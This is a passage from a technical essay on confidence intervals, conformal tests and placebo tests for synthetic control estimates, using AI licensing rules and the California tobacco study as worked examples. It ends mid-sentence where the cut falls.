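The standard error is the square root of this variance. For example, a study might compare one treated country with 20 equally weighted donors, and put equal weights on the 10 months before a rule and the 10 months after it. If the shocks have a variance of 0.25, the variance of the noise is 0.25 × 1.05 × 0.2 = 0.0525, and the standard error is 0.23 launches a month. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.45 launches a month, on either side of the estimate.

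In the previous section's example, synthetic difference-in-differences had a bias of +0.15. An interval of this width would contain the true effect about 90 per cent of the time. With 100 months on each side of the date, the standard error would be 0.07. If the bias stayed at +0.15, the interval would contain the true effect only about 46 per cent of the time.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the bias becomes negligible compared with the noise as the panel grows. They acknowledge that the data can't confirm a central part of this assumption, which is that weights chosen using the untreated observations also work for the treated ones. They write that it has no "clear testable implications". Anything unusual that happens to the treated country after the date counts as an effect of the treatment.

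Their estimates for California's tobacco programme are in packs per person per year, averaged over the 12 years from 1989 to 2000. The intervals in the last column are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 | −59.5 to 4.7 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 | −34.9 to −4.7 |
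| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 | −28.3 to 1.5 |

The two weighted estimators are more flexible than difference-in-differences, but they have much smaller standard errors because they fit California better. Their estimates differ by 6.4 packs on the same data, which is nearly one standard error. Neither standard error is designed to measure the bias that could explain such a difference.

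The normal approximation behind these intervals also requires the number of treated units multiplied by the number of treated periods to be large, so the theory gives no interval for one country in one month. With a single treated unit, the number of donors has to grow faster than the square of the number of treated periods. California has 12 treated years, which is 144 when squared, but only 38 donors. The theory describes ever larger panels and sets no exact minimum, but these numbers give reason to doubt the approximation for California.

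### Intervals from factor models

A factor model can give an interval for a single month because it estimates only part of the treatment's effect. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* splits the effect on one unit in one period into two parts. The systematic part comes from a change in how the unit responds to the factors. The idiosyncratic part is the difference between the unit's shock with the treatment and the shock it would have had without it. Nobody can recover the idiosyncratic part for one unit in one month, so the paper estimates only the systematic part.

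The researcher estimates the factors from the donors over the whole period, then regresses the treated unit's outcomes on them twice, once using the data from before the treatment and once using the data from after it. If the treated country's loading on competitive pressure was 1.5 before the rule and 1.25 after it, and pressure is 2, the systematic effect is (1.25 − 1.5) × 2 = −0.5 launches.

The variance of this estimate is the sum of two parts. One comes from estimating the factor and shrinks as the number of donors grows. The other comes from estimating the loadings and, with a single factor, grows with the square of the factor's value. If the change in the loading has a standard error of 0.1, this part contributes 0.05 launches to the standard error when pressure is 0.5 and 0.2 when pressure is 2. The interval therefore becomes wider when a rule arrives in a surge, which the synthetic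 difference-in-differences formula does not account for.

In simulations with one treated unit, the paper's 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect 91 to 93 per cent of the time with 20 donors and 93 to 95 per cent of the time with 100. But the simulated data came from the kind of factor model the method assumes, and the treatment date was fixed at period 30 of 50 or period 50 of 100. The simulations therefore don't show how the intervals perform when the treatment date responds to a factor.

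Because this estimate targets only the systematic effect, it generally differs from a synthetic control estimate for one unit in one period, even in very large samples. Suppose the rule's systematic effect is −0.5, and that month the country has a shock of +0.4 that it would have had without the rule. The factor model gives −0.5, but a perfectly matched synthetic control with many donors gives −0.1, because the gap between the country and its synthetic control includes the country's own shock. Adding donors doesn't reduce the 0.4, but averaging over many months does, so the two estimates converge.

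For a parliament, −0.5 is probably the more useful number, since the other 0.4 had nothing to do with the rule. But if the country's firms became more sensitive to foreign rivals at about the time of the rule, and parliament acted partly for that reason, the method would wrongly count the whole change in the loading as an effect of the rule.

The California data give some reason to worry about this. The factor-model estimates are close to those of the synthetic control, and their intervals exclude zero in the post-treatment years shown. A test for a break in 1989 also clearly rejects a constant relation between California and the factor. But the paper's search across dates finds the strongest evidence for a break in 1984, five years before the programme took effect. Such a search can miss the true date by some years, so this doesn't prove that California had already changed, but it makes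 it harder to attribute the whole change to the programme.

A large rule may also change the factor itself, for example by reducing competition among the firms it covers. The researcher can estimate a separate factor for the treated units after the treatment if there are many of them. With only one, the paper allows only restricted changes, such as a constant shift, which the regression absorbs into its intercept. The intercept doesn't clearly shift for California (t = 1.38 with one factor and 0.10 with two), but it shifts a lot for West Germany after reunification (t = 11.81 and 6.23). The German shift could come from a changed factor or from a direct change in the country's level, and the regression can't separate the two.

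### Comparing the latest gap with earlier ones

If only shocks remain in the gap between a unit and its synthetic control, the gaps before the treatment show how large those shocks usually are. A later gap larger than almost all of them is evidence of an effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues build a test on this idea, which they call conformal because it borrows from conformal prediction, a way of judging whether a new observation fits in with earlier ones.

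1. Assume a particular effect, say a fall of 1 launch, and undo it by adding 1 launch to the outcome after the treatment. If the assumption is right, the result is the outcome without the treatment.
2. Fit the synthetic control to all the periods, including those after the treatment.
3. Calculate the residual, the remaining gap, in every period, and add up the sizes of the residuals after the treatment.
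4. Rearrange the residuals in time and repeat the sum. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the sum is at least as large as the real one.

With 19 quarters before a rule and one after it, the test compares the last residual with all 20. If the last residual is the largest, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Repeating the test for many assumed effects and keeping those with p-values above 0.05 gives a 95 per cent interval.

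The researcher needs to fit the weights to the earlier and later periods together, so that the fit treats all periods alike. Weights fitted only to the earlier periods partly fit the noise in those periods, which makes the earlier residuals too small and an ordinary later shock look unusual.

If the residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the test is exact. If the rule has exactly the assumed effect, the p-value is then 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the model for the counterfactual is wrong. When shocks persist from one period to the next, the residuals aren't exchangeable, so the researcher shifts the whole series in time and wraps the end round to the beginning, which keeps neighbouring periods together. The test is then only approximately valid, and only if the counterfactual is accurate and the shocks are stationary, meaning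 that their distribution doesn't change over time.

The treatment must not change that distribution either. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this their key identifying assumption. A licensing rule could violate this assumption if it led companies to release products in batches, because the number of launches would vary more from month to month even if the average stayed the same.

They prefer comparisons over time to comparisons across units because comparisons over time require a good model only for the treated unit. Comparing California's gap with other states' gaps also requires a good synthetic control for each of those states.

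This approach needs long records. With 12 months before a model release and one after it, the lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.08. The test of an average effect needs even more data because it first combines the periods into blocks as long as the time since treatment. With 48 months before a rule and 12 months after it, there are five blocks, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.2. Few AI rules or releases yet have long enough records for this version of the test to be useful.

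Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the test to Rhode Island, where a judge unexpectedly decriminalised indoor prostitution in 2003, and find that the change significantly reduced gonorrhoea among women. The surprise makes the example favourable, because it is hard to see why a court ruling would come just when infections were about to depart from their usual pattern. That reasoning does not apply to an AI law passed in response to a surge in use.

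### Separating old errors from new shocks

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, also use earlier gaps to judge the size of later shocks, but they separate this uncertainty from the uncertainty in the weights. They treat the effect as random because it depends on the shock the treated unit would have had. They therefore calculate a prediction interval, a range likely to contain a random outcome, rather than a confidence interval for a fixed number.

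They hold the donors' outcomes at their realised values, both before and after the treatment. The error in the estimate then has two parts:

*error = error from estimating the weights + new shock after the treatment*

The target weights are those that would fit best on average, given the donors' outcomes, and they may not reproduce the treated unit's loadings. To measure the error in estimating these weights, the researcher simulates noise like that in the pre-treatment data and, for each simulation, finds how far the counterfactual could move while the weights still satisfy their constraints.

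The new shock is harder to handle because it occurs after the treatment, when nobody can observe the untreated outcome. It also includes any misspecification, such as a mismatch in loadings. Cattaneo and colleagues offer three ways to judge its size using the residuals from before the treatment. The first uses a mathematical limit on how often large shocks can occur. The second estimates the shocks' average and spread and assumes that their distribution otherwise keeps its shape. The third directly estimates upper and lower limits for the shock.

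Suppose the estimated effect of a rule is −1.0 launches and, with 95 per cent probability, the error from the weights is between −0.3 and 0.3. If the earlier residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the first method limits the new shock to 2.72 standard deviations, or 0.54, in either direction with the same probability. Adding the two bounds gives an interval from −1.84 to −0.16, which contains the effect at least 90 per cent of the time because each bound fails at most 5 per cent of the time. The method is deliberately cautious, as 1.96 standard deviations would be enough if the shocks were exactly normal.

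Cattaneo and colleagues admit that all three methods need strong assumptions linking the periods before and after the treatment, and that these are hard to avoid. They therefore recommend asking how large the new shock would have to be to overturn the result. In this example, the interval would include zero if the standard deviation were 0.26 instead of 0.20. Reporting this lets readers judge whether the months after the rule could have been 30 per cent more volatile than those before it.

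For California, they find that cigarette sales after 1988 were generally below the range predicted without the programme. When they analyse yearly growth in sales instead, only 1989 is clearly outside the predicted range. The two results are compatible, since one sharp fall can leave sales lower for years. But the chart of sales might suggest a longer-lasting effect on growth than the results support.

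The basic interval covers one treated unit in one period. Shi and colleagues describe extensions to several treated units, different start dates and the average effect over all later periods.

### When the date follows the factor

Both of these methods use earlier gaps to show what a later gap would look like without the treatment. In any period, the gap without a treatment effect is the mismatch between the loadings times the factor, plus the leftover shocks. The earlier gaps are therefore a poor guide if the loadings don't match and lawmakers choose the date because a factor is extreme.

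This series can be stationary, but the gap at a date chosen because pressure is high still has a different distribution from the gap at a date chosen in advance or at random. Putting the residuals in random order treats each one as equally likely to come last, when the choice of date makes an unusual one more likely to. In the extreme case, if lawmakers always acted in the quarter when the gap would have been largest anyway, a rule with no effect would get a p-value of 0.05 every time with 20 quarters of data.

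The size of the problem depends on the mismatch and on how much the factor moved before the rule. Suppose a rule with no effect arrives when pressure is 2, and the shocks in the gap are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and calls the gap after the rule significant if it falls outside the range that contains 95 per cent of the gaps before it. The table gives the chance of a false finding. The middle column assumes that pressure varied around 0 with a variance of 1 before the rule, and the last column assumes that it stayed at 0.

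| Mismatch in loadings | Pressure had varied | Pressure had stayed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 89% |

With a mismatch of 0.3, the surge adds 0.6 to the gap. If pressure had varied before the surge, the earlier residuals would already include some of its effect, and the limits would be wider. If pressure had stayed flat, those residuals would contain only shocks. The researcher would then set the limits at ±0.98, and a gap that averages 0.6 would exceed them more than a fifth of the time.

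The conformal test can do better than the table suggests because it refits the weights with the surge included. In the licensing example, if the researcher allows an intercept, then for each assumed effect in Liu's range of −2.2 to −0.2, some blend of donors A and B fits all three periods perfectly. All the residuals are then zero, so the test rejects none of these effects, which is appropriate because the data can't distinguish between them.

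The new fit doesn't help if no blend of donors has the right loading. Suppose the country's loading is 1.5, higher than either donor's, so that the true effect is −3.2. When the researcher assumes this effect, even a synthetic control made entirely of donor B responds too little to the surge, and the last residual is the largest. With a long enough earlier record of the same pattern, the test would reject the true effect.

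A date can also depend on a shock specific to the country, such as the data leak in the previous section. The leftover shocks at that date are then atypical, so the gap is unusual even when every loading matches and the factors are held fixed.

### Better matching, checks and narrower claims

Defenders of this view can reply that these failures come from poor matches, not from holding the factors fixed. If the mismatch is zero, the chance of a false finding stays at 5 per cent however extreme the factor is. They would therefore look for donors with the right loadings, or also match earlier periods when pressure was high, as synthetic difference-in-differences does. This reply is convincing for an outcome with hundreds of similar donors and several past surges, but weak for a national AI rule with a dozen donors and an unprecedented surge.

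Researchers can check for a mismatch before relying on the interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend always running a placebo specification test. The researcher drops the data after the treatment, labels the last few remaining periods as treated, and runs the conformal test again. A significant effect in those periods means that something is wrong with the model or its assumptions.

The absence of a gap in the chosen periods is reassuring only if pressure changed enough during them to reveal a mismatch. With a mismatch of 0.3, a past surge of 2 in pressure would have added 0.6 to the gap. If the surge lasted one month, nobody would notice that addition next to a shock of typical size 0.5. If it lasted 12 months and the shocks were unrelated from month to month, the average shock would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the mismatch would be obvious. If pressure stayed flat,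 the test would pass however large the mismatch was.

A past surge can also help correct the interval. Cattaneo and colleagues don't require the expected residual to be zero, and suggest predicting it by regressing the earlier residuals on the donors' outcomes. If the gap used to widen by 0.3 for each unit of pressure, and the donors' launches indicate that pressure is now 2, the regression can shift the interval by 0.6. This is probably the best answer to selected dates within this view, because it uses the realised surge. But it extrapolates, and a relation estimated at pressures between 0 and 1 may not hold at 2.

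Another option is to treat the weights as uncertain. Koo and Guo (2026), in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, consider two sources of this uncertainty. First, as Liu noted, different weights can fit the earlier data equally well, for example when donors move closely together. In the Basque study, most correlations between the regions with weight and the full set of donor regions are close to one, and small changes to the early data substantially change which regions receive weight. Second, the right weights may change after the treatment.

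The second problem can arise even if every country keeps responding to competition as before. In the previous section's example with donors A and B, noise lowered the best-fitting weight on B from the correct 0.9 to 0.7. If the variance of pressure rises from 1 to 4, matching the loading matters more and the best-fitting weight becomes 0.82. If a rule is passed at the start of a turbulent period, weights fitted to the calmer period before it may therefore be wrong for estimating its effect.

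Koo and Guo keep every set of weights that meets the fitting conditions for the pre-treatment record to within a chosen tolerance. These weights give a range of average effects after the treatment, and they report the one closest to zero. If the range runs from −2.2 to −0.2, they report −0.2, and if it includes zero, they report zero. If the true weights are among those kept, the reported effect is never further from zero than the true effect and never has the opposite sign.

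Ordinary intervals can fail for this cautious estimate because small errors in the data may make the closest point jump from one set of weights to another. Koo and Guo therefore solve many slightly altered versions of the problem, calculate an interval from each, and combine them. The method depends on the tolerance, which the researcher has to choose without seeing how much the weights really changed. Like Liu's range, the method doesn't cover a country whose loading is higher than every donor's.

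Defenders can also make the weaker claim that launches fell below the level implied by their usual relation to other countries. A prediction interval based on earlier gaps can support this claim if the relation was stable before the rule, whatever prompted the rule. To say that the rule caused the fall, the researcher must also argue that the relation would have held through the surge without the rule. An earlier surge of similar size in which the gap barely moved would be good evidence for that. Without one, the researcher has to argue from knowledge of the countries and their industries, and a narrow interval doesn't strengthen that argument.

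## The view that the choice of unit or date is random

Some researchers use design-based inference, which treats only the choice of country or date as random. They hold each country's outcomes fixed, both with the rule and without it, and ask how the estimate would have varied if a different country had passed the rule or the same country had passed it on a different date. The methods in the previous section are model-based, because they derive uncertainty from random shocks to the outcomes.

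Design-based inference suits people who distrust statistical models of whole countries. Chen (2022), in *Synthetic Control as Online Linear Regression*, cites the economists Manski and Pepper, who asked what random process could have generated the United States and its crime rates. A researcher who treats the outcomes as fixed doesn't need to answer that question, and competitive pressure can follow any path. But the researcher does have to say how likely each unit or date was to get the treatment.

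Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, review model-based and design-based methods and advise choosing between them by what the researcher wants to know. Model-based methods usually target an average effect over the different ways outcomes could have turned out, while design-based methods target effects given the outcomes that did occur. The review also gives practical reasons to prefer a design-based method, which are that the researcher knows how the treatment came about or finds the outcomes hard to model. For most AI rules, the outcomes are hard to model, but researchers seldom know how the treatment came about.

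### The placebo test over units

The usual design-based test of a synthetic control repeats the estimate on every donor. Suppose one of 20 countries has passed an AI rule.

1. Build a synthetic control for that country. Average its squared gaps before the rule, and separately those after it.
2. Divide the average after the rule by the average before it.
3. Do the same for each of the other 19 countries, as if it had passed the rule on the same date.
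4. The p-value is the share of all 20 countries whose ratio is at least as large as that of the country with the rule.

If the rule had no effect and each of the 20 countries was equally likely to pass it, the country that did is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds even with a single treated country and a short record, and it requires no factor model.

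Researchers use the ratio because a large gap after the treatment means little for a unit that never had a good match, such as New Hampshire in the tobacco study. They used to drop such units from the comparison. Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, simulate 20 regions with a target of 10 per cent for the rate of false findings. When the test used the average gap, dropping badly matched regions raised the actual rate to 13 per cent. A test using the ratio kept the rate at 10 per cent without dropping any regions.

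The ratio also detected real effects more often than simpler comparisons did. It detected one effect that grew over time in 53 per cent of the simulations, against 44 per cent for a difference in means and 42 per cent for difference-in-differences. A t-statistic calculated from the later gaps detected it in 87 per cent, but would miss an effect that was positive in some years and negative in others. The p-value is valid only if the researcher picks the statistic before seeing the results.

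The test is of the strict hypothesis that the treatment would have had no effect on any unit in any period. Alvarez and colleagues warn that it can therefore reject too often when used to test the average effect, for example when a treatment makes outcomes more variable without changing their average. Firpo and Possebom turn the test into a confidence interval by assuming that the effect is the same size in every region, testing each possible size, and keeping those that are not rejected.

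In the tobacco study, California has the largest ratio of the 39 states, so its p-value is 1/39, or 0.026. The Basque result is weaker. Firpo and Possebom use a one-sided t-statistic and get a p-value of 3/17, or 0.18. When they drop three badly matched regions, it falls to 2/14, or 0.14, which they consider low enough to reject the hypothesis in so small a sample. That seems generous, since most researchers would want a p-value below 0.05, or at least below 0.10.

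### Too few units for a small p-value

The p-value cannot be lower than one divided by the number of units. To reach 0.05, a study with one treated unit needs at least 19 donors, and Alvarez and colleagues recommend 20. For a national AI rule with a dozen comparable countries, the lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, so even a very large effect would not be significant at the 5 per cent level.

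Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, avoid the floor on the p-value by comparing units in threes. For each pair of donors, the researcher builds one synthetic control for the treated unit and one for each member of the pair, using only the remaining donors. The p-value is the share of pairs for which the treated unit does not have the largest ratio of the three. Twelve donors make 66 pairs, so the p-value can take many more values than before.

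With 13 units and a nominal level of 5 per cent, Lei and Sudijono's test guarantees only that false findings occur at most 1/13 of the time, or about 7.7 per cent. The actual rate was often much lower in their simulations. They also ran the test on samples of 30 states from the tobacco data at the 2 per cent level, where the ordinary placebo test can never find an effect. The rate of false findings stayed below 2 per cent, and the new test still detected large effects.

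But these lower rates are averages over many possible sets of outcomes. Lei and Sudijono prove that below the floor, no test without an added random draw can be valid for every fixed set of outcomes and still have any power. Their remedy therefore treats the outcomes as random again, which many users of design-based inference hoped to avoid. For California, the two tests give similar p-values, 0.024 and 0.026.

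### Bias when every unit is equally likely

Synthetic control can be biased even when the treated unit is chosen at random. Bottmer and colleagues show this with an example in which one of three states is treated, each with equal probability. California's earlier outcome is halfway between those of Arizona and New York. If California is treated, its synthetic control is half Arizona and half New York. If Arizona or New York is treated, its synthetic control is California alone.

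Suppose the earlier outcomes were 10 for Arizona, 20 for California and 30 for New York. Without treatment, the outcomes in the next period would be 10, 23 and 30. The table shows the error in the estimated effect for each state that might have been treated.

| State treated | Synthetic control | Its error | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | California | −13 | −16.5 |
| California | Half Arizona, half New York | +3 | +3 |
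| New York | California | +7 | +13.5 |
| Average | | −1 | 0 |

Across the three possible choices of treated state, California's weights as a control add up to 2, but it is the treated state only once. Its rise of 3 is therefore subtracted twice and added once, which gives an average bias of −1 over the three estimates. Bottmer and colleagues construct an example in which the bias gets arbitrarily close to its largest possible value.

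The modified estimator adds an intercept and requires the weights each unit receives as a control to add up to 1 across all the units that could be treated. This makes it unbiased when the treated unit is chosen at random, whatever the treatment date. With only three states, the requirement forces equal weights, which remove the bias but raise the typical error from 8.7 to 12.4. With more states, the weights can usually meet the requirement and still match the treated state well. In the California tobacco data, the modified estimator fits about as well as the original and gives a similar estimate.

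Bottmer and colleagues also run a simulation using average log wages in US states over 40 years. They pretend that one random state received a treatment in the last year and measure each estimator's error. An error of 0.05 is about 5 per cent of wages.

| Estimator | Bias | Root-mean-squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0.105 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0 | 0.060 |
| Synthetic control | −0.007 | 0.051 |
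| Modified synthetic control | 0 | 0.048 |

The ordinary synthetic control has little bias here, and matching on past wages halves the error of a simple comparison. The modified version is most useful when there are few units. Averaged over 20 treatment years, its error with 10 states is 0.061, compared with 0.070 for the ordinary version. With five states, the errors are 0.057 and 0.079, though difference-in-differences does slightly better than the modified version, at 0.055.

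The variance of the modified estimator has a simple form:

*variance = average over all units of (error if that unit had been treated)²*

The error for the treated unit is unknown because it depends on the missing counterfactual. Bottmer and colleagues estimate the variance from the donors and prove that their estimate is right on average, even with one treated unit. The more common method, averaging the donors' squared placebo gaps, can give an estimate that is too high or too low. In the wage data, the two estimates differ negligibly.

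This variance accounts for a surge in competitive pressure. Suppose a rule arrives when pressure is 2 above its earlier average, and half the countries have loadings 0.3 above those of their synthetic controls while the other half have loadings 0.3 below. The surge then adds +0.6 or −0.6 to the estimate, depending on which country passed the rule. These errors average to zero, so the estimator is unbiased in the design-based sense, and the variance includes 0.6² = 0.36 for the surge. The standard error for synthetic difference-in-differences in the previous section would leave this out. But the estimate for the country that did pass the rule is still off by 0.6 in one direction, and the opposite errors that other countries would have had don't reduce it.

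### Random dates

The date can be random instead of the unit. Chen fixes the treated unit and supposes that an opponent who knows how the researcher will pick the weights chooses all the outcomes, between −1 and 1. For each possible treatment date, the researcher fits a synthetic control to the earlier periods and predicts the treated unit's next untreated outcome. Computer scientists call this strategy Follow-The-Leader because it always uses the weights that would have worked best so far.

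Chen compares the total squared error over all the dates with that of the best fixed weights, which someone could choose only with hindsight. With *N* donors and *T* periods, the excess is limited:

*excess squared error ≤ 16N × (log(√N × T) + 1)*

The limit grows much more slowly than the number of periods, so the average excess per period shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer. If every date was equally likely, this average is also the expected excess at the real treatment date. Synthetic control then predicts almost as well as the best fixed weights, whatever the outcomes. But those weights may predict badly if no weighted average of donors resembles the treated unit. Similarly, Chen proves that a synthetic control fitted to each unit's deviations from its own past average does almost as well as the best weighted difference-in-differences.

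The guarantee is too loose to use as a margin of error. With 10 donors and 100 months, the limit on the average excess is 10.8, but no squared error can exceed 4 when outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 20,000 months of data. The guarantee also covers only the first period after the treatment. The result is better taken as a reason synthetic control can work when nobody believes the factor model.

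When the dates are not equally likely, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the probability of the most likely date. If a parliament could have acted in only four of 20 quarters, each with probability 1/4, that probability is five times the 1/20 of a uniform choice, and Chen's limit on the expected squared error is five times as large. The limit grows because a method can predict well in most quarters but badly in the few when parliaments act. If only one quarter was possible, the limit is 20 times as large and useless in practice.

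A researcher who knows the probability of treatment in each period can do better by giving more weight to earlier periods in which treatment was more likely. A match during past surges would then count for more than a match in calm months. The probabilities may depend on past outcomes, provided the researcher knows how they depend on them. Chen's result for this version requires every period to have had some chance of treatment, so it would not cover the parliament that could act in only four quarters.

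### What a surge does to each placebo test

A placebo test over dates has the same weakness. If the gap at the rule's actual date is the largest among 20 quarters, the p-value is 0.05 only if the rule was equally likely to come in any of them. If parliaments pass such rules only when competitive pressure is high, and pressure was high in four of the quarters, the other 16 should be excluded from the comparison. The gap then ranks first of four, and the p-value is 0.25.

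In an intermediate case, a rule might be five times as likely in a high-pressure quarter as in a calm one. The four high-pressure quarters then have a combined weight of 20 and the calm ones 16, so the p-value is 5/36, or 0.14. If the surge had no precedent, the quarter with the rule can be compared only with itself, and the p-value is 1.

Unlike the test of Chernozhukov and colleagues, the test over dates in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) compares the periods after the treatment only with earlier "blank" periods, which the researcher kept out of the fitting. This comparison doesn't help with a surge unless some of the blank periods had one too.

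A placebo test over units compares countries on the same date, so all of them face the same surge. In the previous section's example, where the loadings differed by 0.3, the surge opened a gap of 0.6. That is large compared with the gaps in the same country's calm quarters. But if other countries' loadings differ by up to 0.5 in either direction, the surge opens gaps of up to 1 for them, and a gap of 0.6 is not unusual. The test is valid however the date depends on pressure, as long as each country was equally likely to be the one that acted.

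The unit test fails when the countries most exposed to competition are the ones that regulate. If the country with the largest mismatch always passes the rule, its gap tends to rank first in a surge. With 20 countries, ranking first gives a p-value of 0.05 even if the rule has no effect. Imbens and Viviano therefore require a form of symmetry among the units in the test. The date test avoids this problem if loadings are constant, because it compares a country with itself and the country's mismatch is then the same on every date.

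Alvarez and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for model-based tests. Tests that compare units allow shocks to persist over time in any way, but require errors to be similarly distributed across units. Tests that compare dates allow units to differ, but require stationary errors. The first assumption commonly fails when units differ in size, because outcomes in small states or countries average over fewer people and so vary more. A test that compares raw gaps then rejects too often when the treated unit is small and too rarely when it is large. Dividing each unit's gap by its pre-treatment gaps should help, since units with noisy outcomes also have large gaps before the treatment.

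These errors average out if every country was equally likely to be treated. But the researcher knows that the treated country is small, and Alvarez and colleagues think inference should often account for such knowledge. The remedy is to compare the treated country only with other small countries. If there are five small countries, including the treated one, the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

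When several tests have believable assumptions, the review suggests reporting all the p-values and relying on the largest, which is valid if at least one of the tests is. For an AI rule, this would mean running both placebo tests and relying on the larger p-value. This combined test will miss many real effects. It also isn't guaranteed to be valid when both tests are invalid, which may happen when a rival's success determines both which laboratory rushes out a model and when.

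### When governments and laboratories are not drawn at random

The obvious objection is that governments are not chosen at random to regulate AI, nor laboratories to release models. Random assignment is plausible for natural disasters, and Lei and Sudijono mention earthquakes, whose probability in each region seismologists can estimate. Legislatures, by contrast, act on lobbying, public opinion and what their neighbours are doing. It can also be hard to say what a different assignment would mean. For example, if only three companies can build a frontier model, the other firms in a donor pool could not have released one.

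One reply is to claim less for the placebo test. Abadie and colleagues defended such tests on the grounds that an estimate loses credibility if the same method finds equally large effects where nothing happened, an argument that doesn't require random assignment. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) takes this position and presents its placebo comparison as a "transparent diagnostic", without a guaranteed rate of false findings. Failing the test is then more informative than passing it. If several untreated countries have gaps as large as that of the country with the rule, the estimate is doubtful whatever led to the rule. A pass is weaker evidence because the country may already have been unusual before the rule.

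Another reply is that the probabilities don't have to be equal. If the researcher knows them, the p-value is the sum of the probabilities for all units whose ratios are at least as large as the treated unit's. Lei and Sudijono extend their comparison in threes to unequal probabilities, and Bottmer and colleagues adapt their estimator to them. Bottmer and colleagues also find that for any set of synthetic control weights, some set of probabilities makes the original estimator unbiased. In the three-state example, these are 1/2 for California and 1/4 for each of the other states, so the average error is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × (−13) + 0.25 × 7 = 0.

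Those probabilities are worth calculating for a real study because readers can judge whether they are believable. They are highest for units that are used heavily as controls for others, which tend to be in the middle of the data. AI rules seem more likely to follow the opposite pattern, with the earliest coming from places with unusual numbers of developers or users.

The probabilities of treatment are usually unknown, and *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) develops design-based inference for that case. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026) uses a framework by Rambachan and Roth in which a unit's probability of treatment may depend on its potential outcomes. The framework therefore allows for governments acting on what they expect to happen, which in principle answers much of the objection. However, Alvarez and colleagues point out that the large-sample methods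 of Rambachan and Roth and others need many treated and many untreated units, so they are of little use for studying one national law.

With one treated unit, the practical option is sensitivity analysis. The researcher calculates how unequal the probabilities would have to be to overturn the result. Firpo and Possebom do this by raising the weight of every unit at least as extreme as the treated one. If there are *k* such units among *N*, counting the treated unit itself, and each was Φ times as likely to be treated as any other unit, then:

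*p-value = kΦ / (kΦ + N − k)*

In the Basque study, *k* is 2 and *N* is 14, so the p-value with equal weights is 2/14, or 0.14. It rises to 3/14, or 0.21, when Φ is 1.64. Firpo and Possebom conclude that the Basque result is not very robust, because significant results in simulated data of the same size stayed significant up to a Φ of about 2.7 on average.

California's result is only slightly stronger. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 39, the p-value reaches 0.05 when Φ is 2. Lei and Sudijono get a similar answer from their own test. They let each state's probability be up to Γ times higher or lower than 1/39, and the result holds until Γ is about 1.4. At that value, one state could be almost twice as likely as another to adopt the programme (1.4² = 1.96). They call the result robust to moderate confounding.

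For AI rules, the probabilities could easily differ by more than a factor of two. A country with a large AI industry and an active regulator might easily be ten times as likely as the typical donor to pass the first licensing rule. In a study with as many units as California's, a first-place ranking would then have a p-value of 10/48, or 0.21. Equal probabilities would be easier to defend among countries whose parliaments were debating similar bills at the time, including some bills that failed by a few votes. But there may be only six such countries besides the one that passed its bill, and the lowest possible p-value would then be 1/7, or 0.14.

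## The view that the kind of confounding decides what is random

Some confidence intervals treat only idiosyncratic shocks as random, and others treat only the choice of country or date as random. Both kinds apply the same rule to every study. Imbens and Viviano make the rule depend on what led to the treatment. The researcher holds fixed whatever drove the treatment and treats the rest as random. For example, if a parliament acted in a certain month because competitive pressure was high, the researcher holds pressure at its actual value but treats accidental differences in how strongly countries respond to it as random.

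Their paper dates from December 2023, and Viviano's list of papers, which includes work from November 2025, still gives that date. Newer methods often take the treatment date as given. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) does so, and if the treatment was random, it requires the noise to have the same distribution after conditioning on which unit was treated and when. A government that acted on advance knowledge of its own shocks would violate this requirement.

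### What to hold fixed

A synthetic control only has to match the treated country on the loadings that influenced the choice of which country to treat. The other loadings can differ, but they are unrelated to that choice, so the difference averages to zero over the loadings the treated country might have had.

Suppose pressure is 2 and the country's leftover loading is 0.3 above its synthetic control's. With both held at these values, the estimate is off by 0.6. The estimate is right on average only if the loadings are treated as random, so the interval has to allow for their variation.

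Pressure is different because lawmakers may have picked the rule's date because of it, and the researcher doesn't know how pressure is distributed over dates picked that way. The researcher doesn't need to know, since the leftover loadings average zero whatever the pressure is. The researcher can therefore hold pressure at 2 without explaining why the rule came when it did.

In horizontal regression the roles are reversed, so the factors that didn't influence the date count as random. The researcher holds the treated country's loadings fixed because they may be the reason it acted. Synthetic difference-in-differences needs only the loadings or the factors to match. A researcher who doesn't want to say which of them match has to allow for both sources of variation.

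| Estimator | What may drive the treatment | What the researcher holds fixed | What counts as random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | Any factors, but only a few loadings | Factors | Loadings and shocks |
| Horizontal regression | Any loadings, but only a few factors | Loadings | Factors and shocks |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | As in either row above | Neither | Loadings, factors and shocks |
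| Least-squares factor model | Both, if there are few factors in all | Both | Shocks |

The last row shows the view that only shocks are random. According to Imbens and Viviano, that view is right when the researcher can recover every factor and loading that matters. If a synthetic control matches only some of the loadings, an interval based on shocks alone is too narrow.

### The same estimate with different margins of error

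The assumed source of randomness matters even when the estimate doesn't change. Shen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Same Root Different Leaves*, prove that horizontal and vertical regression by least squares give exactly the same estimate if there is no intercept or limit on the weights, and if the researcher takes the smallest weights that fit. But the variance depends on what the researcher treats as random:

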